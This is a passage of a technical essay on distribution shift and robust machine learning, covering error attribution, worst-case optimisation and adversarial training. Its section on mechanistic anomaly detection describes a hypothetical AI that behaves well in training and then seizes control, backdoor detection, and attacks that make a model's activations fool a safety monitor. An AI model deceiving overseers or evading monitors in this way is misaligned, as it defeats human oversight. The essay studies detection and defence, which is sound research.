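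If the causal order is known, we can change the mechanisms in that order, from causes to effects, instead of averaging over all orders. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes this method. The choice of scanner comes before the error, so the method attributes 17.5 points to the mix and 8 to the new error rate. With ten mechanisms, it requires estimates for only nine combinations, while Shapley values require 1,024. However, it ignores how a mechanism's effect would differ if others had changed before it.

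Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky proposed another division in 2023, which compares the old and new relations between inputs and labels only on inputs that both distributions contain. They define a shared distribution whose density is proportional to

$$\frac{P(x)\,Q(x)}{P(x)+Q(x)}.$$

In the hospital, 64.8% of the shared distribution comes from scanner A and 35.2% from scanner B. Moving from the old mix to the shared one raises the error rate from 7.5% to 13.8%, and these 6.3 points are attributed to harder cases of a familiar kind. Switching to the new error rate on B raises it to 17.3%, and these 3.5 points are attributed to the changed relation between inputs and labels. Moving to the new mix raises it to 33%, and these 15.7 points are attributed to cases that were rare before. If scanner C appeared, the shared distribution would contain none of its scans, so their errors would be counted with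 those of the rare cases. The method needs labelled cases from the target distribution.

The new error rate on B accounts for 1, 3.5, 4.5 or 8 points, depending on the method. Each figure is a correct answer to a different question. Repairing scanner B while keeping the new mix would cut the hospital's error rate by 8 points, from 33% to 25%. Restoring the old mix without repairing B would cut it by 24.5 points. These reductions add up to more than the total rise because either repair would remove the 7 points that the two changes cause jointly. The Shapley values of 21 and 4.5 do not correspond to any repair the hospital could make. They are useful for summarising many changes in figures that add up to the total rise, but a manager choosing between two repairs should use the table of error rates.

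### Describing the change

Sometimes nobody knows which variables or mechanisms to consider. Kulinski and Inouye proposed in 2023 to describe a shift with a transport map, a rule that moves the old cases until they resemble the new ones. An unrestricted map can be too complicated for a person to understand, so they restrict it. One type of map changes only a few features, and another moves all the cases in a cluster by the same amount.

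Suppose that, in suitable units, every scan's brightness rises by 3 and its contrast by 1. The squared distance between the old and new distributions is $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$. A map that changes only the brightness reduces this distance to 1, so it explains 90% of the shift. This explanation is easy to understand, but it does not show that brightness harmed the classifier, which may depend entirely on contrast. The map also pairs patients in the old data with possibly unrelated patients in the new data, so it does not predict how an individual patient's scan would change.

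Language models can describe in words how a distribution has changed. In 2022 Zhong and colleagues gave a language model samples from two collections of texts and asked it to complete a sentence about the difference. A second model then checked how often each proposed description was true of the texts in larger samples. On 54 tasks with human-written descriptions, a version of GPT-3 with no special training proposed a similar description 7% of the time. Training it for the task and checking the proposals raised this to 61%, and a larger model reached 76%. Researchers extended the approach in 2023 to take account of the user's goal, and in 2024 to collections of images.

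A description proposed by the model is only a plausible guess until the hospital checks it. For example, the hospital can check "more patients have metal implants" by counting the implants. But if the model proposes 100 false descriptions and the hospital tests each at the 5% level, about five will appear to be true by chance. The hospital should therefore choose a description using one set of scans and test it on another. Even a confirmed description may be irrelevant to the error rate. To find out, the hospital would have to compare the errors on scans with and without implants, which requires diagnoses.

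### Explaining an output by its mechanism

A model may also produce a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's security cameras will show. Normally it predicts an image of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will be there. But it may make the same prediction when a thief is going to replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the cameras. The prediction is accurate in every case, so checking it against the camera images does not reveal the theft.

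Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and others at ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022. It compares the internal processes by which a model reaches its outputs, rather than looking for unusual inputs or outputs. Xu told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview that a model adding larger numbers than ever before should not cause an alarm if it uses the same method of addition.

1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond really did stay in the vault.
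2. Find an explanation of how the model's internal calculations lead it to predict a diamond on camera in those cases.
3. For a new case with the same prediction, look for a simplified explanation that still accounts for the trusted predictions but not for the new one. If there is one, raise an alarm.

Suppose an explanation contains two routes to the prediction. The diamond's presence accounts for 99.99% of the trusted predictions, and the model's small allowance for tampering accounts for the other 0.01%. If step 3 lets us omit routes that account for up to 0.1% in total, we can leave out tampering. The simplified explanation then fails on a case that depends on tampering, and this failure raises the alarm. But an equally rare harmless route, such as an unusual reflection, would raise the alarm too.

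A more basic problem is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of an explanation for this purpose. ARC wants a "heuristic argument", which is weaker than a mathematical proof but precise enough for a computer to check. Number theory gives a simple example of what such an argument should distinguish. If $n$ is prime, $x^n$ and $x$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$, for every whole number $x$. The same is true for 561, which is not prime ($561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$). A program that relies on this test gives the same output for 561 as for a prime, but for a different reason. A slightly different test can quickly tell the two apart. ARC does not know whether a quick test always exists when an output has two clearly different causes.

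Filan objected that bad reasoning may already be part of the normal mechanism. He imagined an AI system that plans every day to behave well until day 50 and then seize control. If training ends on day 40, the system always behaves well in training, and on day 50 it carries out the same plan it has had all along. Xu replied that an explanation of the good behaviour must include the fact that the date was always before day 50. Once that stops being true, the explanation no longer applies, and the detector should raise an alarm even if nobody can tell what the system will do next.

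The reply works for this example but causes false alarms. A system trained only on data from before 2024 has also never encountered the date 2024, which is harmless. For the simplest setting, Xu suggests collecting more trusted cases. If a million of them come from the same distribution as the new cases, previously unseen mechanisms should occur in only about one new case in a million. This does not help when the distribution has changed. Filan also pointed out that the result depends on how broadly one describes a mechanism. At a very general level, a system waiting for a chance to take over reasons the same way before and after the chance arrives.

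The detector might also block useful new behaviour, such as a clever way to stop a thief. ARC has suggested adding a second sensor, for example a pressure plate under the diamond. If a new defence succeeds, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there, as usual. If a thief places a picture in front of the camera and a weight on the plate, they agree for another reason. The detector could ignore new ways of protecting the diamond and raise an alarm only if the usual explanation doesn't account for the agreement. This is still a sketch because it depends on a definition of an explanation, which is missing.

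Researchers have made more progress on the related problem of detecting backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues analysed a game in which an attacker inserts a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger and a defender has to recognise the trigger when it appears. They proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all circuits of moderate size. A universal detector is therefore probably impossible, though one could still exist for the models that ordinary training produces.

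Experiments have had mixed results. In 2023 Roger and colleagues built four text datasets to test whether methods could distinguish real success from tampered measurements. Some methods did better than simple baselines on most of the datasets, but none reached the best possible performance. In 2025 Johnston and colleagues took existing language models trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts, and tested many detectors that used the models' internal activations. Some detectors separated normal from abnormal behaviour very well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks.

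These detectors measured unusual activity inside a model but did not find explanations of the kind ARC wants, so their failures do not refute the original proposal, but do show that activations alone are an unreliable substitute. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues demonstrated a further weakness by optimising attacks to make a model's activations look harmless to a monitor. In one test, the monitor's detection rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%, while 90% of the attacks still made the model comply.

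## Minimising the worst-case risk over possible distributions

A hospital that expects its data to change can look for a predictor that does tolerably well on every distribution it considers possible. Statisticians describe this choice as a game. The learner picks a predictor $f$, and an adversary then picks the target distribution $Q$ from a stated set $\mathcal{U}$ to make the risk as high as possible. The learner wants to solve

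$$\min_f \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; R_Q(f).$$

This expression equals the minimax risk, the smallest worst-case risk that any predictor can achieve over the set of distributions. Methods that minimise the worst-case risk in this way are called distributionally robust optimisation.

Suppose the hospital can keep its present classifier, which errs on 5% of scans from scanner A and 30% of scans from scanner B, or switch to a cautious one that errs on 12% of scans from either. In the training data, where B supplies 10% of the scans, the present classifier is better, with an error rate of 7.5%. If B's share could rise to 80%, the present classifier's worst-case error rate is 25%, so the cautious one is the minimax choice. The two are equally good when B supplies 28% of the scans, so the minimax choice depends on whether B's share could exceed that.

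The choice of set is the method's assumption about future data. If the set contains only the source distribution, the game reduces to ordinary training. If it contains every distribution, the best strategy with two labels is to toss a coin, which gives an error rate of 50% whatever the adversary does. If the actual target distribution lies outside the set, the minimax risk gives no guarantee about performance on it.

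### Any labelling that fits the training statistics

Ziebart's plan to assume the worst new data consistent with past observations was a game of this kind. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, had already worked it out for covariate shift. Their learner is given the distribution of target inputs, which a hospital could estimate from unlabelled scans. The adversary chooses the probability of each label given the input, but these probabilities must match certain averages in the source data, such as the share of scans that show tumours.

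The game uses the log loss, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the predictor gave to the true label. A prediction of 50% always has a loss of one bit. A prediction of 99% has a loss of 0.01 bits if it is right and 6.6 bits if it is wrong.

Let $\phi(x,y)$ be the list of quantities whose averages the adversary must match, and let $c$ be their source averages. The constraint is

$$\sum_{x,y} P(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\phi(x,y) = c.$$

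By a theorem that Liu and Ziebart take from earlier work, the learner should predict the labelling that is most uncertain on the target inputs among all those that satisfy the constraint. Uncertainty here means entropy, the average log loss of a predictor that knows the labelling. To find the maximum, we give each constraint a multiplier and set the derivative with respect to each $p(y \mid x)$ to zero:

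$$-Q(x)\big(\ln p(y \mid x) + 1\big) + P(x)\,\theta\cdot\phi(x,y) + \lambda(x) = 0$$

The vector $\theta$ holds the multipliers for the averages, and $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities for each input add up to 1. Solving for the probability gives

$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\;\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\right).$$

This would be ordinary logistic regression without the ratio, which is the inverse of the density ratio used for reweighting. With two labels, the ratio multiplies the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the quotient of the two labels' probabilities.

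In the two-scanner hospital, the ratio is $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$ for scanner A and $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$ for scanner B. If $\theta$ gives a scan log-odds of 2, the probability would ordinarily be 0.88. Multiplying by the ratio raises the log-odds to 9 on scanner A, where the probability becomes about 0.9999. On scanner B, the log-odds fall to 0.25 and the probability to 0.56, because predictions are uncertain where training data were scarce relative to the expected use.

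The multipliers also change, because the new predictions must still match the source averages. Suppose 88% of training scans with a certain shape show a tumour, the shape is equally common on both machines, and this overall share is the only statistic the learner uses. Logistic regression then predicts 88% on both machines. After refitting, the robust classifier predicts 92% on A and 52% on B.

The robust classifier is so cautious about B because the overall figure of 88% is almost no evidence about that machine. The figure would be the same if none of B's scans with the shape showed a tumour and 98% of A's did, or if all of B's did and 87% of A's did. On the target data, logistic regression has an average loss of 2.5 bits in the first case and 0.26 bits in the second. The robust classifier has a loss of 0.88 bits in both cases and in every case between them, because averaging over the target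 multiplies the exponent by $Q(x)$, which cancels the denominator and leaves $P(x)$. The loss then depends on the true labels only through source averages, which are fixed.

If the shape means a tumour 88% of the time on both machines, the robust classifier does worse than logistic regression, still losing 0.88 bits when logistic regression loses only 0.53. The robust classifier also doesn't protect against concept shift, because the adversary's labelling applies to both source and target.

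Unlike reweighting, the method can handle a scanner C that was absent from the training data. For C the ratio is zero, so the robust classifier gives every label the same probability. At the other extreme, it is nearly certain about inputs that are expected to be rare in the target data. A doctor should not take a probability of 0.9999 on scanner A literally, because it is that high partly because errors on A have little weight in the target average.

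The prediction depends heavily on which statistics are matched. If the hospital matches the tumour rate for each scanner separately, the multiplier for B adjusts until the prediction equals B's own rate, and the ratio has no effect. If there are too few statistics, the adversary can match them all with accurate labels where target scans are rare, and leave the rest uncertain. To overcome this problem, *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) develops a version with kernels, which can represent a very large number of statistics.

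Reweighting is a special case. If an expert is confident that the reweighted source averages are correct for the target, the learner can require the adversary to match those averages instead. The solution is then the classifier that minimises the reweighted log loss. Reweighting therefore assumes that a few heavily weighted cases give reliable averages for the whole target.

Liu and Ziebart compared the robust classifier with ordinary and reweighted logistic regression on four public datasets, covering mushrooms, cars, finished games of noughts and crosses, and nursery-school applications. They drew biased source samples and unbiased target samples 50 times from each dataset. The robust classifier's average loss was significantly below one bit, the loss from predicting 50% every time, on all four datasets. Both logistic regression methods had losses significantly above one bit on the first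 three. On the nursery data, both did better than the robust classifier because the patterns they had learned also held in the target.

A minimax loss can never exceed one bit, because the learner can always predict 50%, so part of the success follows from the design. The biases were also artificial, and Liu and Ziebart measured log loss rather than accuracy. A classifier that usually picks the right label can still have a terrible log loss because of a few confident mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that the method avoids overconfidence, but does not show that it makes fewer errors.

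### Predicting numbers, and a loss function from the same game

*Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (2016) extends the approach to numerical labels. The user supplies a base prediction to fall back on, with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. Write $r(x) = P(x)/Q(x)$ for the inverse density ratio, $m(x)$ for the estimate learned from the data and $a$ for its precision. The prediction is a normal distribution with

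$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2(x)} = \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + r(x)\,a, \qquad \mu(x) = \sigma^2(x)\left(\frac{\mu_0}{\sigma_0^2} + r(x)\,a\,m(x)\right).$$

Suppose the base prediction for a tumour's size is 20 mm with a standard deviation of 10 mm, and the data suggest 30 mm with $a = 0.03$. On scanner A the prediction is 29.3 mm with a standard deviation of 2.6 mm. On scanner B it is 22.7 mm with a standard deviation of 8.5 mm, and on an unknown scanner C it is the base prediction.

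*Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses these formulas to evaluate a new decision rule from records made under an old one. For example, a hospital might want to estimate how patients would do under a new rule for choosing drugs, when its doctors rarely chose the drugs the new rule favours. The robust estimates beat the rival methods in over 90% of the conditions where only the rule changed, and in over 72% of those where the population could also change. The 1,260 conditions combined a limited number of standard datasets, rules and shifts, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

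The same game can improve ordinary training. Most users want to minimise the number of errors, but doing so directly is usually computationally intractable, so training minimises a substitute loss. Fathony, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, derived a substitute by letting an adversary choose labels that match the training statistics and scoring the game by its error rate. If $g_j$ is the classifier's score for label $j$ and $y$ is the true label, their loss is

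$$\max_{S}\; \frac{\sum_{j \in S}(g_j - g_y) + |S| - 1}{|S|},$$

where $S$ can be any non-empty set of labels. Suppose a pneumonia scan gets scores of 1 for "pneumonia", 0.8 for "healthy" and −1 for "lung cancer". The maximum comes from the set of the first two labels, which gives a loss of $(-0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.4$. If all three scores were equal, the loss would be $2/3$, the error rate of a random guess.

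This loss is Fisher consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising it gives the classifier with the fewest possible errors. Two popular losses for support vector machines with more than two labels lack this property, and a third has it but can be inaccurate in practice. On 12 datasets with simple linear features, Fathony and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 81.6% for the new loss, 81.0% and 81.3% for the two inconsistent losses, and 68.8% for the other consistent one. With richer features, all four methods had accuracies between 84.8% and 85.1%. The experiments used random splits of each dataset, so they did not test what happens when the data change. Fathony, Asif and colleagues (2018) extended the derivation to other losses, such as those that penalise a mistake more the further it is from the true label.

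Ziebart and two collaborators also applied the adversarial approach to drawing boxes around objects in photographs, a task on which people disagree. The Future of Life Institute's interview with him reports an improvement of more than 16% over the best method that trained on altered copies of the images. That result concerns ambiguous labels more than a change in distribution.

### Other sets of distributions

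Liu and Ziebart's adversary chooses labels for known inputs. Much of the other work lets the adversary choose the inputs too. One option is to cap the density ratio, so that no case becomes more than $B$ times as common as in the source. The adversary then does best to put as much weight as possible on the cases with the highest losses. The worst-case risk is the average loss over the worst $1/B$ of cases, a quantity that financial analysts call conditional value at risk. It can also be written as

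$$\min_t\; \Big\{\, t + B\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\ell - t,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

Only cases with losses above $t$ contribute to the average, so training concentrates on the hardest cases. Some of these may be hard only because they are mislabelled.

The worst case depends heavily on what the adversary can reweight. In the middle column of the table, the adversary can change only the mix of scanners, while in the last column it can reweight individual scans.

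| Cap on the density ratio | Worst error, only the mix changes | Worst error, any scans reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 15% |
| 8 | 25% | 60% |
| 10 | 30% | 75% |

With a cap of 8, B can supply at most 80% of the scans, so the worst-case error is again 25%. An adversary that reweights individual scans can make the misclassified ones eight times as common, which raises the error to 60%. This is the correct worst case for that set of distributions, but it assumes that the classifier's mistakes influence which patients come to the hospital.

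A cap on the density ratio rules out inputs that never occurred in the source. A Wasserstein ball allows them. It contains every distribution that the adversary can make by moving the source cases an average distance of at most $\varepsilon$, using the optimal-transport distance described earlier for conformal prediction. For logistic regression with fixed labels and no limits on the inputs, the worst-case loss (in natural logarithms) has a simple form:

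$$\text{ordinary loss} + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|$$

Here $\|\theta\|$ is the length of the vector of weights. Penalising large weights is a standard way to prevent overfitting, so this result gives a common habit a second justification. But the adversary approaches the limit by moving a tiny share of scans an enormous distance, which isn't how a new scanner would change them. (Limiting how far each single input may move gives the adversarial risk, a separate problem.)

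Known groups make a more realistic set. If the training data record which scanner made each scan, the learner can minimise the highest error rate on any scanner:

$$\min_f \max_{g}\; R_g(f)$$

This protects against every mix of the groups, because a mix's error rate is an average of the groups' error rates and cannot exceed the highest of them. It does not protect against scanner C, or against an unrecorded group within scanner A that has a high error rate.

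Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that this objective can fail with large neural networks. In one task, the network had to tell from photographs of celebrities whether a person had blond hair. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training data, and ordinary training classified only about 41% of them correctly in new photographs. Minimising the worst group's loss gave the same result, because the network could fit every training photograph and the loss was already close to zero in every group. Adding a strong penalty on large weights prevented the network from fitting every photograph and raised accuracy for the worst group to about 87%, while average accuracy fell by a point or two. Idrissi and colleagues reported in 2022 that training on equal numbers of cases from each group gave competitive results, so this simpler remedy may work nearly as well.

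### When the worst case changes nothing

Hu and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for many sets, the minimax classifier is the ordinary one. The last column of the table shows why. When the adversary can reweight individual scans up to a cap of $B$, a classifier with a source error rate of $R$ has a worst-case error rate of $BR$, up to a maximum of 100%. A classifier with fewer source errors therefore never has a higher worst-case error rate. The calculation raises the hospital's estimate of its risk but gives it no reason to change its classifier. Hu and colleagues proved similar results for sets defined by f-divergences, such as the chi-squared divergence. Their theorem applies to error rates in classification, so worst-case methods may still be useful for predicting numbers.

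Hu and colleagues themselves proposed addressing this by giving the set more structure. If the adversary can change only the mix of scanners, the ranking of classifiers can reverse, as it did for the present and cautious classifiers at the start. Guo and colleagues similarly criticise earlier methods for judging decision rules. Those methods allowed any change of a certain size in patients, treatments and outcomes together, so they can be too conservative to be useful when the relation between treatment and outcome is stable.

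Ordinary training may also be enough because the model is right. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) gives the example of linear regression when the true relation is linear. Let $\beta$ be the true weights and $\hat\beta$ the estimate, and suppose that no input vector is longer than 1. The extra squared error at any input is then at most $\|\hat\beta-\beta\|^2$. On the source, the average extra error is at least $\lambda\|\hat\beta-\beta\|^2$, where $\lambda$ measures how much the source inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. So for every possible distribution of inputs,

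$$\text{extra target error} \;\le\; \frac{\text{extra source error}}{\lambda}.$$

*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) describes a similar earlier result for a class of models fitted by maximum likelihood. If the model is correctly specified, plain fitting to source data is minimax optimal under covariate shift, with no limit on the density ratio, so the learner needs neither reweighting nor an adversary. The weakness is the reliance on correct specification, because a straight line fitted to a curve can be accurate where the training data lie and badly wrong elsewhere, and source data alone may not reveal the difference.

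Minimising worst-case risk can also favour a classifier that does much worse on one distribution for a small gain on another. Suppose scans from B are so blurred that no classifier can get below 29% error on them, while 5% is possible on A. The present classifier errs on 5% of A's scans and 30% of B's. A classifier that errs on 15% and 29% has a lower worst-group risk, but switching to it would reduce the error on B by only one percentage point and raise the error on A by ten. Minimax regret instead minimises the largest gap between a classifier's error rate and the lowest possible rate for that distribution. The present classifier's largest regret is one point and the other's is ten, so the hospital would keep the present one.

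### Comparisons with ordinary training

In 2021 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested fourteen methods on seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs, paintings and sketches. They trained each classifier on some domains and tested it on a new one. The methods included worst-group training and several others designed to handle distribution change. With the same network and the same tuning effort, none beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Many earlier reported gains had apparently come from comparison with poorly tuned baselines.

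These tests are difficult for worst-group training because its set of possible distributions contains only mixes of the training domains, and a sketch is not a mix of photographs and paintings. WILDS, a benchmark of natural shifts that Koh and colleagues published in 2021, includes both shifts to new groups and shifts to new mixes of the training groups. On tissue scans from a new hospital, average accuracy was about 70% with ordinary training and 68% with worst-group training, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. In recognising toxic comments, where the same groups occurred in training and testing, worst-group training raised accuracy for the worst group from about 56% to 70%. The method evidently helps when the target is a new mix of recorded groups, but there is little sign that it helps with new groups.

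Cha and colleagues (2021) later improved the results on five of the datasets in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark without using an adversary. They averaged a network's weights over many steps of ordinary training.

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* proposes minimising a quantile of the risk over domains, as a compromise between the average and the worst case. With 20 hospitals and a quantile of 90%, the learner would minimise the error rate that 18 of them do not exceed. The method outperformed leading alternatives on datasets from both benchmarks, but the evaluation focused on quantiles, which favoured a method designed to minimise them. The method also assumes that new domains come from the same source as the training domains. It therefore still relies on exchangeability, now of hospitals instead of patients, and 20 hospitals are a small sample.

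### Learning features that hide the change

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) replaces the adversary that picks distributions with a detector of distribution change. The method learns features, a network's internal summary of each input, on which the detector finds no change across the training data. Features that look the same in January and June may also look the same next year. The method needs no data from the target and no record of groups, but the training cases must stay in the order they were collected.

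The detector is a conformal test martingale, whose wealth $M_t$ grows when the features change. Its nonconformity score is the distance from a case's features to those of the nearest other case. Training minimises

$$\text{average prediction loss} \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} M_t,$$

where $T$ is the number of training cases and $\lambda$ sets the importance of hiding the change. Ranks change in jumps, so Majumdar uses smoothed versions that allow gradual adjustment of the network. For concept shift, the detector compares only cases with the same label. This distinction matters to a hospital. If tumours became more common during training, any feature that revealed them would change in frequency, and a detector applied to all cases together would penalise the network for using it.

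Majumdar's simplest experiment has two input numbers. The sign of the first agrees with the label 75% of the time in both training and testing. The sign of the second agrees 100% of the time at the start of training, but this falls steadily to 70% by the end and is only 10% in the test. Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on the second number, because it is right 85% of the time on average during training, and this classifier fails in the test. A classifier that ignores the second number can reach 75% accuracy at best. Majumdar reports that the new method came close to 75% over ten runs.

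An appendix gives a less favourable picture. It shows average accuracy over five runs for different values of $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 67% | 72% |
| 100,000 | 74% | 57% |
| 500,000 | 70% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 69% | 56% |

The main experiment used a $\lambda$ of 500,000, for which the appendix gives a test accuracy of 63%, well short of 75%. Majumdar calls the method relatively insensitive to $\lambda$, but test accuracy varies by 16 points across values of $\lambda$. A user without target labels also has no obvious way to choose $\lambda$, since the value with the best training accuracy has nearly the worst test accuracy. Changing the amount of smoothing lowered test accuracy to 51% in one case.

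A second experiment involved classifying handwritten digits whose colour was a misleading clue. The colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in the first half of training, 60% in the second half and 10% in the test. The method performed about as well as invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every domain. Invariant risk minimisation had an advantage because it was given the time of the colour change. In the last experiment, a simulated robot was trained to put a block into a bowl, using 300 demonstrations with three combinations of table and bowl colours. With a new combination, the ordinary policy's performance dropped sharply, while the policy trained to hide the change remained reliable.

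These are small demonstrations, and, as Majumdar says explicitly, the test changes were mostly larger or reversed versions of changes already present in training. The robot's tables and bowls varied only in blue and green, so features could stay the same under every change in training and still respond to red. Even within blue and green, a rule that calls an object a bowl if it has little green and much blue could make the training data look unchanged but fail on a bright green bowl. In the hospital, the method could learn to ignore the difference between scanners A and B if the training record covered a switch from one to the other, but that switch would not train it to ignore whatever is peculiar to scanner C.

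## Minimising the risk from adversarial inputs

Adversarial risk is the expected loss when an adversary may alter each input within stated limits before the predictor receives it. If the adversary can add any change $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$, the adversarial risk is

$$R^{\varepsilon}_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

The maximum is inside the expectation, so the adversary chooses a separate change for every input. An adversary that reweights the population chooses once how common each kind of case will be, and cannot alter the cases themselves.

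Suppose the two-scanner hospital already gets 5% of the scans from A and 30% of the scans from B wrong, and permitted changes can reverse its correct answers on another 10% of the scans from A and 20% of the scans from B.

| What the adversary can do | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5% |
| Raise B's share of scans to 80% | 25% |
| Alter each scan | 18.5% |
| Both | 43% |

A reweighting adversary can only exploit mistakes that the classifier already makes, but an adversary who alters inputs creates new ones. In the 2020 edition of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, an ordinary network classified 94.78% of CIFAR-10's small photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0% when attack programs could change each of an image's 3,072 numbers by up to 8/255 (about 3%) of its range.

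When labels stay fixed, adversarial risk equals the worst-case risk over the distributions in an ∞-Wasserstein ball, which lets each case move by at most $\varepsilon$. If the adversary moves each input to the worst point it can reach, the resulting distribution is in this ball, and no distribution in the ball can be worse, because each of its cases also lies within $\varepsilon$ of an original. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains this equality. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves it for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) works out the technical conditions for error rates. The Wasserstein ball described earlier limits only the average distance that cases move. If that limit is also $\varepsilon$, the ball includes every distribution in the ∞-Wasserstein ball, so its worst-case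 risk is at least as high.

### A linear example

Take a classifier that answers "tumour" when the score $2x_1 - x_2$ is positive. The input $(0.3, 0.2)$ has a score of 0.4. If the adversary can change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, the most damaging change lowers the first and raises the second, which reduces the score by

$$\varepsilon\,(|2| + |-1|) = 3\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the worst input is $(0.2, 0.3)$ and the score falls to 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the worst input is $(0.15, 0.35)$ and the score falls to −0.05, which reverses the answer. The answer is safe as long as $\varepsilon$ is below $0.4/3 \approx 0.133$. If the adversary's limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change rather than to each coordinate, the safe distance is $0.4/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.179$.

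The same arithmetic helps explain why tiny changes can fool image classifiers, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of an image's 3,072 numbers a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every number by 8/255 in the most damaging direction moves the score by 0.96. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically move it by 0.017. Testing a classifier with random noise therefore gives little information about its adversarial risk.

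### Training on altered inputs

Deep networks have no simple formula for the worst change to an input. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) searched for it with gradients and trained the network on the results. This method is called adversarial training.

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change to each, within the limit.
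2. Calculate how the loss responds to each of an image's numbers, and move every number one step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring any number that has passed the limit back to it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, then continue with the next batch.

The search in steps 2 and 3 can miss the worst change, and then the measured risk is too low. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that such searches find similar maxima, but it cannot rule out a worse change that gradients do not lead to.

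The best networks in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 photographs under the strongest attacks tested. A later, standardised set of attacks called AutoAttack lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 44.04%. On the 2020 leaderboard, four other defences had accuracies below 2%, and the best had 65.87%.

In an April 2026 copy of RobustBench, the leading network correctly classifies 73.71% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and 93.68% of unaltered ones. The second entry scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that defence lowers this to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best accuracy under attack is 42.66%, with 75.22% on unaltered images. The leading CIFAR-10 network dates from 2024 and the leading CIFAR-100 network from 2023, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*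 (2026) still ranks both first, so progress on this benchmark has evidently slowed.

### What robustness costs

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. Tsipras and colleagues showed in 2018 that this can happen even with unlimited data. For example, one prominent feature of a scan might give the right answer 90% of the time, while thousands of faint features together give it 99%. An adversary who can shift every faint feature slightly may be able to reverse their combined effect. A classifier that relies on the faint features then errs on 1% of ordinary scans and nearly all altered ones, while one that uses only the prominent feature errs on 10% of both.

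Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured how much less accurate 186 robust networks from the leaderboard are than ordinary networks on unaltered images. The last two columns give the average difference in percentage points. One compares the robust networks with the best ordinary network on the same data, and the other with an ordinary network of identical design, where a published figure exists.

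| Images and permitted change | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Against best ordinary | Against same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per number | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per number | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per number | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The last column is the fairer estimate of what is lost by making a network robust, because the best ordinary networks often have better designs. But only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 networks have exact matches, and the networks in each pair may differ in training data and methods. A user choosing between available products may still care more about the comparison with the best ordinary network.

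Whether a robust network is worth its lower accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often attacks occur. The best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison classifies 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. If attacks always fool it, the leading robust network makes fewer errors overall only when adversaries alter more than about 7% of the images. A user for whom errors under attack are much more harmful than ordinary ones would switch at a lower attack rate.

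### Why the usual losses can fail

Surrogate losses, the substitute losses used in training, can fail when an adversary alters the inputs. Let $\alpha$ be the classifier's score, with its sign reversed if the true label is negative, so that a positive $\alpha$ means a correct answer. The logistic loss, $\phi(\alpha) = \ln(1+e^{-\alpha})$, is easy to minimise because it is convex (its graph never bends downwards). In ordinary classification it is also consistent, meaning that minimising its average also minimises the error rate.

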